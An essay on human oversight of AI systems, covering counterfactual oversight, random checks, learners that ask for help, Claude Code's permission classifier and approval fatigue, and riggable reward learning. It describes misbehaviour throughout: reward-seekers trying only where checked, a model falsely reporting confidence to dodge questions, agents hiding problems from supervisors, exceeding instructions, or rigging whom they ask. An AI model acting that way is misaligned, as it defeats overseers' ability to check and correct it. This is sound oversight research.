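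Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises a related concern about systems whose main motive is to perform well in training and evaluations. Such systems have a reason to try hard only where someone can check their work, and their motives may change once they are in use. Much of the work people would most like to hand over, such as long research projects, is hard to check.

The reply is therefore right about work that a good grader will check, if the model also has accurate beliefs about that grader. Developers cannot easily confirm that these conditions hold, because a reward-seeker would also do well on the tests they would use. They could extend the grader's influence by making any piece of work liable to be checked. A reward-seeker that expects only a 1% chance of a check still predicts a higher reward for work that would pass. But once it can tell which cases people will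 check, it loses this reason to behave well in the others.

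## Acting on predicted answers and asking only now and then

Developers can ensure that any piece of work could be checked by choosing at random which cases to check. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, proposed doing this through counterfactual oversight, which puts what he calls a human in the counterfactual loop. The system acts on its prediction of a person's answer every time, and asks the person in only a small random share of cases.

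### A person behind a coin toss

Whenever the system needs a human judgement, it follows four steps:

1. It tosses a biased coin that rarely comes up heads. In Christiano's example the probability is 0.001%, or one in 100,000.
2. On heads, it gives a person the relevant context and asks for a judgement, which may arrive long after the decision.
3. Whether the coin shows heads or tails, it predicts what the person would say if it had come up heads.
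4. It decides as though the person had given the predicted answer.

An assistant that tidied folders this way would delete the ones it expected the user to be willing to lose and send the user only one of every 100,000 requests.

The main attraction is that the person has time to answer carefully. Someone who answers only one request in 100,000 can spend a day on it or consult colleagues. Christiano even imagines a whole democracy giving the answers. The system then predicts the careful answer for every decision and acts on it, even where nobody would have had time to consider the decision carefully.

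The system must predict what the person would say if asked, without knowing how the coin will land. The answers it gets after heads test these predictions. Because those cases are a fair sample of all the cases, the predictor's average error on them estimates its average error on the rest. If the system knew that the coin had come up tails, no answer could prove its prediction wrong. It could then predict carefully after heads and carelessly after tails, and its record would not show the careless errors.

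Christiano gives two reasons why the chance of heads cannot fall to zero. The first is that people who never step in may forget what they are supposed to do. This is a weak constraint, since one person could oversee thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day. The second is that the predictor needs data. A capable system can get much of it elsewhere. For example, if it hears someone say "Please be careful with those boxes", it can predict an objection to any plan that involves dropping them. A weaker system needs frequent direct answers, but many similar systems can share those answers.

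If a system with a strong predictor fails, either it predicted wrongly or the person would have made the same mistake. Christiano suggests comparing the system with the people it would replace. Researchers could record the circumstances of past decisions, then test which of the two better predicts what long deliberation would conclude. If the system does, the case against automating the decision weakens, especially where people have to decide quickly or under emotional pressure.

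The scheme does not make a system cooperate. A system trying to exclude people could corrupt the predictor, just as it could tamper with the channel they use to answer.

### Doing what the overseer would approve

Christiano's approval-directed agents use predicted judgements to choose every action. Such an agent estimates how highly its human overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

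This limits what Arthur can achieve. An approval-directed chess player chooses the moves that Hugh would think good, even if it could find better ones. But Christiano expects its failures to be milder. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur works half-heartedly, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal may pursue it against Hugh's wishes and hide the problem.

Unlike the office-supplies machine in the argument about fully updated deference, Arthur has no fixed goal to defend. It would accept a change to its design if it predicted that Hugh would approve. But if Arthur is confidently wrong about Hugh, it may predict that Hugh would approve of it resisting the correction.

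Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under its vehicle, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh would instead rate the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge would hold, because it is safe and only slightly slower, Arthur takes the detour.

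The more actions Arthur compares, the more likely the highest predicted rating is to reflect a mistake by Hugh, as with over-optimised reward models. One reader of the proposal imagines a computer that simulates Hugh's reaction to every possible action and finds one whose description would brainwash him into approving. Christiano proposes making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed too, so that Arthur would search for such an action only if Hugh would approve of the search. It is unclear how developers could train a system to work this way throughout.

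### What random checks catch

If developers check a random share r of decisions, and a certain kind of bad decision occurs m times, then

chance of checking at least one = 1 − (1 − r)^m.

Suppose the assistant works for many users and makes a million decisions. In 100 of those decisions, it wrongly predicts that the user would let it delete tax records. The last column of the table assumes that the person who checks such a case notices the problem only half the time.

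| Share checked | Number of checks | Chance of checking at least one bad case | Chance of noticing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.001%** | 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| **1%** | 10,000 | 63% | 39% |
| **5%** | 50,000 | 99.4% | 92% |

Checks at Christiano's rate would almost certainly miss the problem. Even if 10,000 checks found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 0.03% (300 bad decisions in a million) at the usual 95% confidence level.

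Low checking rates work better for systems that make very many decisions and share what they learn, because checks are more likely to catch at least one bad case when there are more of them. If a fleet of assistants made a billion decisions and the same 0.01% went wrong, that would produce 100,000 bad cases, and checking 0.001% of decisions would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

A check also comes too late to prevent a mistake in the case it examines. The system acts without waiting for the person's answer, so the tax records have already gone by the time anyone objects. The objection can protect the next user, but that isn't enough if a single mistake is a disaster.

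### Choosing which answers to check

Christiano has posed an open problem about how to choose the checks better. Each day a predictor answers 100,000 questions, and a person has time to answer one of them. The day goes badly if any prediction is unacceptable. Over any sequence of questions, the predictor's total surprise at the true answers exceeds that of an acceptable predictor by at most 10 bits. On a bad day, the excess for that day is at least 1 bit.

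If the person answers one random question each day, the answer reveals on average only 1/100,000 of that day's excess. The predictor can therefore have about 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days, or more than 2,700 years, before the answers correct it. A predictor only 10 bits away from an acceptable one can still do serious damage if its errors are concentrated in questions that people almost never check.

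Christiano doubts that any method could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days in the worst case. In that case, about 1,000 equally plausible models of the person each make one unusual prediction, all on different questions, so the answer to one of these questions may rule out only one model.

A predictor that kept an explicit list of hypotheses could get close to this limit if it gave the good ones at least a thousandth of the total probability. Each day the person would answer the question on which the hypotheses disagreed most. But a large neural network gives an answer without listing the alternatives. Developers could have the network predict which questions it will answer badly, though a surprising answer may be due to noise in the person's behaviour. Expected information gain separates ignorance from noise by comparing hypotheses, which nobody can see in a large neural network.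 Christiano also wants a method that works when the errors are adversarial, as if someone had placed them where the checks were least likely to find them.

### Asking when predictors disagree

One way around the opacity is to run several predictors. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* assumes that one is good, the others may be arbitrarily bad, and nobody knows which is which. If the system searched for questions on which the predictors disagreed, a bad one could deliberately disagree about a strange question that would be harmful to ask a person.

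The scheme therefore considers only questions that come up during normal work. If predictors with good records disagree significantly about one, the system asks the person, uses the answer, and scores every predictor on it. Otherwise it uses the prediction they share. A bad predictor can still wait for an ordinary question, but it cannot make the system ask one of its own choosing. It might also force a pause at a bad moment, such as during an emergency. The system could partly remedy this by looking ahead for likely disagreements, as long as the search is too weak to find questions that a bad predictor has carefully prepared.

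*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a strict standard for learners of this kind. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true, and an adversary chooses the inputs. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within a set margin of the truth or say "I don't know", after which it is shown the answer, possibly with noise. A single wrong answer counts as failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The learner may say "I don't know" only up to a fixed number of times, however many inputs it receives.

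If H is finite and the answers contain no noise, a simple method meets the standard. The learner answers when all the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks. Each question rules out at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most |H| − 1 times.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight on every visit unless a second regular is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict which groups will fight. With 10 regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, but only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles. A learner that memorises each group might have to ask 1,024 times, while one that compares the 90 hypotheses asks at most 89 times.

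A learner that must never be wrong may have to ask far more questions. For one class of rules on n yes-or-no features, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that must not err may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners between these extremes, which may make some mistakes in order to ask fewer questions.

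Noisy answers make more questions necessary. To estimate the probability of a single yes to within ε, with at most a δ chance of failure, Li and colleagues' method asks ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) times. If ε and δ are both 5%, an assistant would need 738 independent answers to learn how often users approve one kind of request.

### An imitator that asks when its models differ

To allow for a teacher who behaves partly at random, a learner can compare the probabilities that different models of the teacher give to each action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system that imitates a person, called the demonstrator. The system keeps a large set of models of the demonstrator and uses only the few that fit best. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those few models gives, and it asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

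Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.9 that the user would delete a folder and 0.1 that they would keep it, while another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any model gives it, so it deletes the folder with probability 0.6 and keeps it with probability 0.1. It asks the user with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the models agreed exactly, it would never ask, even if they all gave each action a probability of 0.5.

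Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge, it stays unlikely, within a stated bound, when the imitator acts. In their toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three demanding clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models. Across 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

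The proof assumes that one of the models describes the person correctly. The designers must also estimate how probable that model was at the start, because this determines how many models the system should take seriously. If the system takes too few seriously, it may leave out the correct one, but taking more seriously makes it ask more often.

Vanessa Kosoy sketches a related rule for yes-or-no questions in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a forum post about this work. The rule assumes that hostile hypotheses start with a total probability of at most ε. The system answers only if the hypotheses predicting one answer outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, so that the hostile ones cannot have decided the result. With ε at 0.1, it would answer yes if yes had a weight of 0.5 and no had 0.3, but it would ask the teacher if the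 weights were 0.35 and 0.3.

Christiano replies that the number of questions depends on how ε compares with the starting probability of the true hypothesis. He thinks there is a significant chance that the ratio is 2^100 or more, which would make the rule useless. Running many hypotheses at once could also take too much computation, and all the well-behaved systems might stop to ask at the same moment.

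The size of the ratio depends on whether a hostile model of a person can be simpler than an honest one. michaelcohen expects that it can't, because a hostile model has to compute both the honest answer and when to depart from it. Christiano objects that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects this and several other arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity's survival.

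### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner for which a single mistake can be irreparable. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities across all rounds is the learner's chance of surviving the whole run. Its regret is the mentor's chance of surviving minus its own. The learner never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor.

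In general, the task is impossible. For example, situations might lie along a line divided into many short sections, where knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the learner predict it in the next. If the learner asks in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero as T grows, it must guess in most sections. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case its regret approaches 1 as T grows, which means it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

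The positive result needs two main assumptions. First, the mentor must follow a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough for an ordinary learner to master. Second, knowledge must carry over between similar situations. If the mentor took an action in situation x′, then in situation x that action can be less safe than the mentor's own choice by at most L times the distance between x and x′. The mentor does not have to be perfect, but the learner only becomes nearly as safe as the mentor.

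The learner asks for two reasons. In a small random share of rounds, it asks in order to improve its model of the mentor. It also asks whenever the situation is unfamiliar, meaning that it is not close to any situation in which the mentor took the action that the learner now proposes. If n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation, then, apart from constants and logarithms,

regret ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1)) and share of rounds with a question ≤ T^(−1/(4n+2)).

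Both fall to zero as T grows. The random questions limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit how much harm each mistake can do. If the learner acts wrongly in a familiar situation, the mentor has taken the same action in a very similar situation, so the action is almost as safe as the right one.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use different settings that make the arithmetic easy to follow. The learner asks at random with probability T^(−1/(2n+2)) and treats a situation as unfamiliar beyond a distance of T^(−1/(n+1)). With one dimension, and again leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are:

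| Rounds | Random questions | Mistakes | Largest risk per mistake | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 million** | 3.2% of rounds | 32 | 0.001 × L | 0.032 × L |
| **1 trillion** | 0.1% of rounds | 1,000 | 0.000001 × L | 0.001 × L |

The longer run has more mistakes, but each does so little harm that the total risk is lower. This learner keeps asking throughout, unlike a robot that obeys everything during a trial period and then decides for itself.

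The 2025 work also covers learners that must achieve a goal, not just survive, in environments where some actions can't be undone. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward. A learner that can learn only by trying them can't know which to choose, but a mentor can tell it. Plaut and colleagues prove that the learner's average reward per step approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls toward zero. They believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with infinitely many states and no resets.

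The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. With 10 dimensions, the share of random questions takes about 10^22 rounds to fall to 10%. Plaut and colleagues say that such rates are barely better than asking all the time and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that collecting data in advance could reduce the number of questions.

The learner must also measure distances between situations perfectly. In one example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to place the two far apart. Similarly, if the assistant has no feature for a possible audit, it would treat the tax records as familiar and delete them without asking.

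Even with a perfect measure of distance, if the mentor approved every deletion without looking, the learner could delete everything and still satisfy the theorem. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a learner that pays for an expert's answer and then corrects it. It bounds the learner's total loss, including the loss while the learner is still finding out which answers are worth paying for and how to correct them. Because the learner treats the answer as advice rather than a veto, a wrong correction could override a sound refusal.

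In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that has no mentor to ask and can only act or do nothing. Doing nothing is always safe, but the learner learns nothing from it. Acting can bring a limited gain or an unlimited loss. They prove that a learner can have an infinite expected loss if it starts by trying things no matter how unfamiliar they are. Their cautious learner starts from situations where it knows acting is beneficial and avoids acting in situations too different from those. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no learner can be sure of doing well.

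### Asking when unsure or asking at random

A learner that asks only when it is unsure can choose the questions that teach it most, and can ask them before it does any harm. But it has to judge its own confidence accurately, and *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence in more than one case in five. Agreement among several predictors doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since they may share a mistake. Random checks don't depend on the learner's confidence, but they miss rare cases and usually happen after the learner has acted.

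Suppose developers can answer 10,000 questions about the million decisions in the earlier example. If the assistant is unsure whether to delete tax records, it asks about the first one it finds and deletes none. If it is confidently wrong about all 100, a policy of asking only when unsure won't catch any of them. Random checks have a 63% chance of catching at least one if they use all the questions, and a 39% chance if they use half. Developers who split the questions evenly between random checks and cases where the assistant is unsure therefore lose some protection against confident errors, but can still prevent the errors it is unsure about.

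How the learner decides when to ask also affects how much it controls what people see. If it asks only when it reports being unsure, a reward-seeker that expected an unwelcome answer could report that it was sure and avoid the question. It could not avoid random checks this way, provided it could not predict or influence when they happened.

Developers can improve the odds by checking more often where mistakes would do the most damage. If 20,000 of the million decisions are deletions, 5,000 random checks among them would cover a quarter and almost certainly include at least one of the 100 tax folders. The other 5,000 questions could still go to cases where the assistant is unsure. Coding agents that ask permission before certain kinds of command divide actions by risk in a similar way. Someone other than the learner has to decide which actions count as risky, and a harmful action that nobody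 thought to include would get no extra checks.

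## Permission prompts in coding agents, where users nearly always said yes

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, and some commands can delete data or send it elsewhere. Until August 2026, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, required approval by default before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Developers who found this tiresome could turn off all prompts with an option named "dangerously skip permissions". In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced another option, in which a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether to allow an action.

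Anthropic made the change because users approved almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August. As of June, 62% of users had also at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

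On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### How the classifier decides

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read files freely, and it lets the agent edit files inside the project because developers can review and undo those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier before they run.

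The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removes the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions.

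The classifier has to judge what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project), and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies.

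When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also lists actions that no mode approves automatically, such as deleting certain critical folders.

In Anthropic's early tests, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' sessions. With both stages, that rate fell to 0.4%. But both stages missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

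In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the user's words as consent. For example, a request to "Clean up the PR" (the proposed code changes) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic calls such remarks "approval-shaped evidence" and has not found a fix that does more good than harm.

### A planted command

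Users approved 97% of requests. Most of these were probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and an attentive user would approve those too. The approval rate could therefore come from careful users with a well-behaved agent or from users who approve everything without reading. Telling them apart requires observing how users respond to requests they should reject.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the classifier's verdicts on the same commands.

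| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers would have added little as a second check after the classifier, since they refused only six of the 116 commands that it missed.

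Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the planted commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Developers protecting their own work might be more careful. Anthropic also makes the product that won the comparison. The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts lead to careless approval, but notes that the classifier missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists instructions hidden in material the agent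 reads.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also leaves out every session that the safety systems did not flag.

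### Predicting the click and judging the harm

A developer could instead have replaced the prompts with a model that predicts the user's click. A program that always predicted "approve" would be right 97% of the time but would block no commands. Even a perfect predictor of the testers' clicks would have allowed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, because the testers approved them. A system that takes over the user's job of preventing harm should therefore be judged by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, not by how accurately it predicts approval. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) apply this standard to human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

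The approval ratio is the rate at which good work passes divided by the rate at which bad work passes. If nearly all ordinary prompts concern harmless commands, people approve about 97% of harmless commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, a ratio of 1.12, so their approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe. The classifier allows about 99.6% of harmless commands and 11% of dangerous ones, a ratio of about 9, so its approval is much stronger evidence. Both ratios are rough because they combine rates from different tests.

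Even with these error rates, most of the classifier's blocks could be mistakes. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of a million commands the classifier would block 890 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and about 4,000 harmless ones. This is tolerable because a wrongly blocked agent can usually find another way to do the task.

Predicting the user's decision makes more sense where the right answer depends on the user's preferences. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes an assistant that learns which personal data someone is willing to share, and reports that it predicted people's decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when it was confident. But the participants were responding to scenarios described in a study. A model trained on clicks users made while doing other work would also learn their carelessness. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao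 and colleagues (2026) advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

Users' answers were harder to predict when Claude Code presented a plan before starting work. They rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. To someone who knew only these rates, an answer about a plan would carry 0.96 bits of information on average, and an answer about a permission 0.19 bits. The rejections of plans probably reflect real disagreement rather than noise, because a plan describes the work in words the user can judge and comes up once instead of hundreds of times.

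### Commands that hide their effects

Independent tests have found that the classifier does much worse under some conditions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones among the 160 actions that reached it. Across all 253 actions, including file edits that the classifier never saw, auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the different tasks and do not consider the results contradictory.

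The text of a command also may not reveal what it will do. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a project's settings can make it delete the source code as well. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly destroyed a file. They paired each task with another that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

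Without an approval system, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under auto mode. Auto mode also blocked 3.9% of the matching harmless tasks. The researchers ran the classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own, so their results are better evidence about the design than about the product's exact error rates.

They then tested a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, has an AI model review the observed effects, and undoes the command if the model rejects them. Harm fell to 7.8%, and the system blocked only 1% of the harmless twins. When the model had to predict the effects instead of observing them, harm fell further, to 3.9%, but the system also blocked 61.8% of the twins. The predictions were too uncertain for the model to distinguish a dangerous tool from a harmless one.

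People who read only the command face the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### How people supervise agents

People can do much better than the testers in Anthropic's study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these. They had only 18 prompts to read, all in plain language. Their job also differed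 from the testers', because an unrequested action is not necessarily dangerous, and some participants may have welcomed it.

Reducing the number of prompts did not make people stricter. A model passed only ten requests on to a second group, including all seven that went beyond the task, and the group blocked 54% of those seven. A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, and participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

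In surveys, many developers admit to approving actions without reading closely. Of 107 practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of 203 developers surveyed often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% compared with 43%). This difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much each developer used agents.

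### Whether supervision weakens the supervisor

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. Good supervision takes skill, attention and an understanding of the work, and people lose all three when an agent does the work and they only approve it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in on the rare occasions when that is necessary.

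Training could make the problem worse. If developers treat all approvals as evidence of success, including hasty ones, agents may learn to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, which encourages even hastier approval. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what its supervisor will not inspect could keep problems there. They present this feedback loop as a risk but do not measure it. The decline in Anthropic's study fits their account of fatigue, but it happened within single sessions, and their evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other uses of automation and AI.

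Auto mode removes many of the tiring prompts and does not depend on the user's attention for each command. But it gives users less practice reviewing commands, and when it returns a decision to them after repeated blocks, they may have to judge work they haven't been following. Anthropic's study did not test how well people decide in that situation. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

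Developers may also be shifting their attention instead of losing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In their own survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. This fits the high rejection rate for plans, which users can check for misunderstandings and wrong directions.

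Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing whether supervisors are still paying attention by planting known errors in an agent's work, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. This tests the supervisor, unlike random checks of the agent's decisions, which test the agent. An employer could respond to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

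## When asking changes the answer or gives permission

Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than they rejected individual permission requests, so their answers depended heavily on what the agent asked. The wording of a question also matters, because people often have no settled preference until they are asked.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

In a well-known study published in 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of this group chose the certain programme. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so that the certain one meant 400 people would die, and only 22% chose it.

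If the two groups were alike, the wording would have changed the choice of at least half the participants. A learner that knew about this experiment could predict what most people would answer to either version, but it could not tell from either answer alone which programme they preferred. It could look for a settled preference by asking the same person both versions and comparing the answers.

A longer conversation can also shape the values behind a choice. *The limits of corrigibility* describes the valet of an ageing billionaire who wants to give money to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes one good. The valet could draw attention to administrative costs, to animals or to the billionaire's own community. Each would lead to a different charity and leave the billionaire with different values, and every one of these outcomes would fit the original vague idea. The valet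 cannot settle the matter by predicting the billionaire's decision, because the decision depends on what the valet says.

In the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano replies that a good assistant would influence people's values only in ways they want. Another commenter objects that people may have little idea how they want their values to change, in which case the assistant's own tendencies would largely determine the result.

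### First reactions and considered judgements

People may also answer differently after time to think. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

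In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm. But some users who sent personal messages that Claude had written for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues did not measure how often such regret followed a thumbs-up, so the two findings may concern different people. Still, they show why a system that perfectly predicted the thumbs-up might fail to predict the regret.

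Christiano's counterfactual oversight relies on a learner predicting considered judgements, and the examples it needs to learn from are much scarcer than clicks. Careful thought also may not lead to a unique answer. The billionaire could deliberate for a week and still reach a conclusion that depended on which facts the valet presented first.

### Choosing whom to ask

A learner that can foresee how the answer depends on the question can choose the wording, the moment or the teacher that will produce the answer it prefers. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse this for a learner that works out its goal from people's answers while it is already pursuing that goal. Its learning process is a rule that gives the probability of each possible goal R after a complete history h of actions and observations. If the learner follows a policy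 π, the goal it expects to end up with is

expected goal = Σ P(h | π) E[R | h],

where the sum runs over all histories. E[R | h] is a mixture of the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities after h. The process is unriggable if, at every stage, this expected goal is the same for every policy. Otherwise it is riggable, and the learner can steer itself toward a goal that is easier to achieve. A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner cannot change, and answers merely reveal those facts.

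In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Banking is easier, so the banker's goal yields a reward of 10 and the doctor's goal a reward of 1. Whether the child can rig the process depends on what the parents would say:

| What the child believes | Goal after asking the mother | Goal after asking the father | Learning process |
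|---|---|---|---|
| **The parents agree, with either answer equally likely** | 50% banker, 50% doctor | 50% banker, 50% doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| **Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss** | 50% banker, 50% doctor | 50% banker, 50% doctor | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| **The mother will say banker and the father doctor** | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the last case, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. It asks the mother, since 10 is more than 1. It would do so even if asking her carried a penalty of 1 under both goals, because 9 is still more than 1. Asking the father would then be one point better under either goal, so the child would give up a guaranteed point to acquire the easier goal.

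Armstrong and colleagues also simulated a learner that walked across a small grid to reach a parent, the banker's money or the doctor's stethoscope, losing 0.1 for each step. In one version, both parents would always say "doctor", and the learner avoided them both. Without an answer, its goal remained an even mixture of the two careers, so it went straight for the money and scored 4.9 by that mixed goal. It scored −0.1 by the goal that either parent would have given it, when it could have scored 0.9. So when a learner can predict that an answer would lower its score, it can do better by its own measure if it doesn't ask.

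### What it would take to rule rigging out

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose designers tell a learner to pursue whatever goal someone writes and puts in an envelope an hour from now. The learner can write its own goal and put it in the envelope. If the designers instead tell it to pursue the goal someone would have written if nobody had switched the learner on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope, because its own note contains no information about what a person would have written.

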